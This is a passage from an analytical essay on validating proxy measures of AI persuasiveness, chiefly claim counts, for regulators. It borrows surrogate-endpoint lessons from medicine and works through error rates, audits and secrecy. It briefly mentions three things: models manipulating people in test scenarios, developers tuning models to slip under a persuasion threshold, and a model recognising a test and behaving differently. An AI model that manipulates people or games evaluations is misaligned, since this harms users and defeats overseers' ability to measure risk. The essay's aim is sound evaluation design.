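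*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics benchmarks as an example. If several of them measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. But if the same models did equally well on every other kind of test, the scores would be weak evidence of mathematical reasoning in particular. The paper argues that fair regulation of AI capabilities needs both kinds of validity.

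Existing benchmarks often lack one or the other. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models quite differently. Among capability benchmarks, however, knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as with other knowledge benchmarks, so they may all measure one general ability.

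BBQ, a popular benchmark of social bias, may partly measure reasoning ability. One question describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only result on bias, so some of the progress they report may just be better reasoning.

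Two tests can also agree because they use the same method. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or an automated judge, predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. This is a reason for caution about the claim count, because the 2025 and 2026 studies that support it have the same lead author, and in both, participants rated British policies from 0 to 100 after a text chat. Independent teams with other methods might find a weaker link.

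Weak agreement doesn't always mean that a test is bad. Doctors assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs that needn't correlate. Persuasion may be similar, which would help explain why automated persuasion tests agree so little. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite another study in which six models played out six situations in which they could manipulate. How often a model manipulated in one situation was almost unrelated to how often it did so in another (average correlation 0.055). If persuasion is several abilities, a regulator needs a separate proxy for each.

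For a persuasion marker, discriminant validity mostly means not being a disguised measure of text length or general capability. Researchers can check this with a partial correlation, which removes whatever a third quantity explains:

partial correlation = (r_mp − r_mc × r_pc) ÷ √((1 − r_mc²)(1 − r_pc²))

Suppose the marker correlates with persuasiveness at 0.50, and each correlates with general capability at 0.70. The partial correlation between the marker and persuasiveness, controlling for capability, is then 0.01 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.02. A regulator who already had ordinary benchmark results would learn almost nothing more about persuasiveness from the marker.

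The limited evidence for the claim count is encouraging. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that are thought to be the same size but had different additional training. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive and stated far more facts. A measure of model size would have missed this difference in persuasiveness. A proper check would compare claim counts, general capability and measured persuasion across a few dozen models.

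### What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

A drug trial that measures survival can take more than a decade, so researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint*, an outcome they can measure sooner that stands in for the one patients care about.

The best-known failure involved heart rhythm. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in about three quarters of them, and the researchers then randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo.

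After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo, according to Journal Watch (1991). That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Extra heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs also killed people in some way that the surrogate didn't measure. A style rule could fail similarly if a developer trained a model to state fewer facts and the model learned to use emotional pressure instead.

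*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors also read too much into the failure, later applying the result to heart conditions that CAST had not studied. A proxy's failure in one setting, like its success, may not carry over to another.

In 1989, the year of the first CAST results, the statistician Ross Prentice set out formal criteria for a surrogate. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain the main one, that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the real outcome. For a persuasion score, this would mean

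average attitude change, given the score and the model = average attitude change, given the score

Once an official knows a text's score, learning which model wrote it should not change the official's prediction of how much the text will change attitudes. The score must also predict attitude change, and anything that changes the score must also change attitudes on average.

The claim count comes close to meeting the main criterion when AI is compared with people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the gap between them was only 0.9 points after adjusting for the number of claims, with an interval from −3.0 to 1.1. That interval still allows for a gap of 3 points, so the result doesn't prove that there is no difference. The claim count fails the criterion when AI models are compared with each other, since Grok-3 made the most claims in the 2025 comparison but came third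 in persuasion. Few surrogates in medicine meet the criterion either. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical researchers, calls the Prentice criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

### Predicting for a person and predicting for a treatment

Statisticians now usually check separately whether *patients* with a better surrogate do better, and whether *treatments* that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer in which only the link for patients held. Among patients who took drugs before surgery, those the drugs left with no detectable cancer later had relapses and similar setbacks at less than half the rate of the others. Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients,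 a treatment's effect on this surrogate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on later outcomes.

One likely reason is that some cancers are easier to treat, so they disappear more often and return less often, whichever drug the patient takes. The same problem arises in chatbot conversations when interested participants stay longer.

Even a perfect correlation between claim count and persuasion within each model's conversations would not validate claim count as a way to compare models. Suppose an old model's conversations contain 4, 6 or 8 claims and move people by 6, 8 or 10 points, respectively. A new model's conversations contain 8, 10 or 12 claims and move people by 4, 6 or 8 points. Within each model, each additional claim goes with one more point of persuasion. But the new model averages 10 claims and 6 points, while the old one averages 6 claims and 8 points, so ranking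 them by claim count would wrongly put the new model first.

Some surrogates work for comparing treatments. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients who had one type of early breast cancer, the effect of treatment on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. It takes about 6 years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for a fifth to die. Using the surrogate could therefore halve the length of a trial.

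A regulator who compares AI models needs this kind of evidence about models instead of treatments. Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments is unusual in setting numerical standards for it. According to Weir and Taylor, the institute considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% interval for R² is at least 0.72. It doesn't accept a surrogate if the lower end is 0.49 or less.

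The best result for the claim count is an R² of 0.89 across 13 groups of persuaders. By a standard approximation, the lower end of its interval is about 0.67, which falls in the institute's middle category. The 2025 correlation, based on only eight prompts, would fail, because the lower end of its interval corresponds to an R² below 0.01.

### Six checks

A regulator could combine these ideas into six checks, best done in this order:

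1. Name the target outcome. No experiment can measure "dangerous persuasion" until someone defines it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington policy institute, recommends specifying the harmful outcome, the threshold, who is trying to cause the harm and what they could already do without the model. One possible target is the extra money that a lone fraudster could raise for a fake charity by using the model.

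2. Predict the outcome for new models and topics. Researchers should publish their predictions before running the experiment, and the score should predict better than length or general capability does. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders. About 76% of the variation in the results reflected real differences between the experiments instead of chance, so success in one setting is a poor guarantee of success in the next.

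3. Change the feature in a randomised experiment and see whether the effect on people changes.

4. Set a threshold and measure its error rates. The regulator needs to know how many dangerous models would pass and how many harmless ones would fail.

5. Pay a skilled team that knows the rule to get a persuasive model under the threshold, then measure how much of its persuasiveness is left.

6. Repeat the validation for each generation of models. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until the disease worsened was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.98 across 10 trials. A later analysis of 22 trials put it at 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that patients had gained more treatment options after their disease worsened, which weakened the link.

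### What the error rates would mean

*Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless models that it clears. Suppose both are 90%, and 5% of models are dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones. So 45 of the 140 flagged models (32%) are dangerous. Of the 860 models the test clears, 5 (0.6%) are dangerous.

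Now suppose developers deliberately evade the test, and its sensitivity drops to 30%. The 30% is assumed because nobody has measured how much evasion would lower sensitivity. The table also shows what happens if half of all models are dangerous, which might happen if models keep improving.

| Dangerous models | Sensitivity | Flagged, out of 1,000 | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Share of cleared models that are dangerous |
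| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 90% | 140 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 30% (assumed evasion) | 110 | 14% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 90% | 500 | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 30% (assumed evasion) | 200 | 75% | 44% |

With evasion, passing the test only lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 3.9%. The number of flagged models also falls from 140 to 110, so an official who tracked only this number might conclude that models were getting safer.

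The third row involves no evasion, and the test is as accurate as in the first row, but a cleared model is about 17 times as likely to be dangerous because dangerous models have become more common. A regulator therefore can't keep relying on an old estimate of how safe a cleared model is, even if the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Measuring sensitivity also requires enough dangerous models to test. A test with 90% sensitivity would have a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching all of n dangerous models, which falls below 5% when n reaches 29. So the test would have to catch 29 out of 29 for researchers to be 95% confident that its sensitivity was above 90%. If 5% of models are dangerous, finding 29 would mean testing about 580 models on people. The largest study so far tested 19 models. Researchers could count each combination of model and prompt as a separate case, but combinations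 that share a model would provide less independent evidence.

### How the claim count does

| Check | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named target outcome | Partly met | The studies measured attitudes just after a chat, which is a clear outcome but not a harm |
| New models and topics | Partly met | The link appeared again with newer models, but a prediction for Grok-3 would have been nearly 8 points too high |
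| Changing the feature | Partly met | Throttling reduced both claims and persuasion, but also changed length and speed |
| Threshold with known error rates | Unmet | Nobody has agreed on a dangerous level of persuasion or measured the errors |
| Motivated team | Unmet | The studies did not include anyone trying to lower the count and keep the effect |
| Each new generation | Partly met | There were large studies in 2025 and 2026, but no regular programme |

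Validating the proxy against the wrong outcome would undermine all the other checks. Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable link between changing attitudes and getting petition signatures, so a claim count that predicted attitude change perfectly might still fail to predict action. If the regulator's concern is fraud, for example, researchers would need to repeat the validation with an outcome closer to handing over money.

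The result for new models is the most encouraging. The 2026 researchers added professional canvassers and three more sets of AI conversations to their analysis, and the relationship between claims and persuasion held. But so far the studies have mostly fitted a line to new data, which is easier than predicting the data in advance.

Researchers could fill some of the gaps at modest cost. To test whether a motivated team could evade a threshold based on claim count, they could compare a persuasive model with a version altered to make few claims. Given the 19-point standard deviation in final attitudes, detecting a 2-point drop in persuasion would take 16 × 19² ÷ 2², or about 1,400 people per version. If the altered version lost much less than 2 points, the claim count would be unsafe as a public threshold.

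Readability and confident wording would already fail the second check, since neither has reliably predicted which persuader is more effective.

### Clearing, triggering and monitoring

A proxy needs the most validation when a good score lets a model skip human testing, because every danger it misses then reaches the public and a developer close to the threshold has a strong reason to evade it. The EU code moves in this direction by letting lightweight benchmarks help exempt a model from external evaluation. A proxy used this way should pass all six checks, but the claim count does not pass them all.

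A regulator could leave a margin for error, but it would then avoid fewer human trials. Suppose it considers an effect of 10 points dangerous, and the proxy's predictions have a typical error of 3 points. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model with a true effect of 10 points to about 5%, it should clear only models with a predicted effect below 10 − 1.64 × 3, or about 5 points. Models with a predicted effect between 5 and 10 points would still need a human trial, even though many would be harmless.

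Errors matter less when a high score triggers a human trial, because a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary experiment. With the error rates in the first row of the table, a regulator would run 140 trials instead of 1,000 and still find 45 of the 50 dangerous models. The claim count may already be good enough for a laboratory to decide which of its own models to test first.

But if a high score is the only way to trigger a trial, every model with a low score is effectively cleared. A regulator can reduce this problem by also testing a random sample of low-scoring models. If it tested a tenth of the cleared models in the 5% evasion example, it would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 35 dangerous ones.

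That calculation relies on having 1,000 models. A regulator that saw 20 new models a year would expect one of them to be dangerous. With evasion, the test would miss 0.7 dangerous models a year on average, and auditing a tenth of the cleared models would catch only 0.07 a year, or one every 14 years. The regulator would do better to test most of the models on people.

Monitoring deployed chatbots is harder in one respect, because a rule that flagged individual conversations would produce mostly false alarms. A company could instead compare a chatbot with its past behaviour. If an update doubled the number of claims in its answers about elections, the company would have reason to repeat the human trial. CSIS likewise recommends reassessing models after material changes in performance. An unchanged number of claims would prove little, since the model could still have become more manipulative.

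### Whether an imperfect proxy is worth having

The argument from cost is weaker than it first appears. The 2025 study needed so many participants because it compared many models, prompts and training methods. Measuring one model with one prompt is much easier. With 500 people in each of two groups and the 19-point spread, the 95% interval extends

1.96 × 19 × √(2 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.4 points

on either side of the estimate. Even at an assumed £10 per participant, this would cost £10,000. It would be enough to distinguish a model that moves people by 4 points from one that moves them by 12. Bringing out a model's full ability would take more prompts and more people, but the cost would still be small for a company that can afford to train a leading model.

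Speed is a better argument for using a proxy. Data collection for the 2025 study took more than five months, and even a small trial takes time to design, approve and run. A developer may produce dozens of internal versions before choosing one to release, and it could compute a claim count for each overnight.

The strongest argument for using a proxy is ethical, since some kinds of persuasion are too harmful to test on people. But for the same reason, researchers can't validate a proxy on them directly, so they have to validate it on harmless topics and hope that its relationship to persuasiveness carries over. Even so, a proxy can provide some information where a direct test is impossible.

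Drug regulators can sometimes rely on a surrogate before it is fully validated. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant accelerated approval to a treatment for a serious illness when a surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The FDA began developing this route in 1992, in response to AIDS, when people would have died waiting for complete evidence. Companies must usually run further trials to confirm the benefit.

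Such exceptions can become routine. Weir and Taylor report that 73% of the drugs the FDA licensed in 2018 went through some form of expedited approval, many of them for conditions such as gout that were not life-threatening and already had treatments. In a review of 194 cancer approvals based on surrogates, 61% had no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* reports that some follow-up trials failed to confirm a survival benefit or contradicted it.

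AI regulators also have less reason to hurry than the FDA did with AIDS drugs. Patients can die waiting for a useful drug, but a short delay to a new chatbot usually does its users little harm, since they can keep using the old one. The delay hurts the developer more, and may also do more harm to people who urgently need an improvement. A proxy is therefore easier to justify as a reason to add human trials than as a replacement for them.

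### Whether to keep the features secret

A regulator could make evasion harder by not revealing which features it measures, or by changing them from year to year. But a company that can't find out what the law requires can't plan to comply, and it can't easily check or challenge a decision against it. Courts and companies could reasonably object to a ban based on undisclosed features.

Secrecy may not last long either. Suppose the regulator uses one of 16 known features, and a developer can submit new versions and see whether each one passes. The developer could identify the feature in four attempts by lowering half of the remaining candidates in each version (2⁴ = 16). Changing the feature every year would make this harder, but the regulator would need several features that all track persuasion. So far it has only one promising feature, and rotating it with readability or confident wording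 would make the test less accurate.

The regulator could instead publish the target and the method but keep the test's topics, prompts and timing secret. A developer would know, for example, that its model must not raise donations to a fake charity by more than a stated amount, but not which charity or instructions the examiners would use. To prepare, the developer would mostly have to make the model less able or less willing to persuade people in this way, though the model might still recognise the test and behave differently. Independent auditors could see the full details, which would follow CSIS's advice to disclose enough for auditing without helping people misuse the model.

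Secret features are easier to defend when they only select models for a human trial. Tax authorities, similarly, publish the rules for what people owe without revealing exactly how they choose whom to audit. A company whose model was selected would face extra work and some delay, but the decision about the model would depend on the trial, whose rules the company could read in advance and whose results it could challenge.
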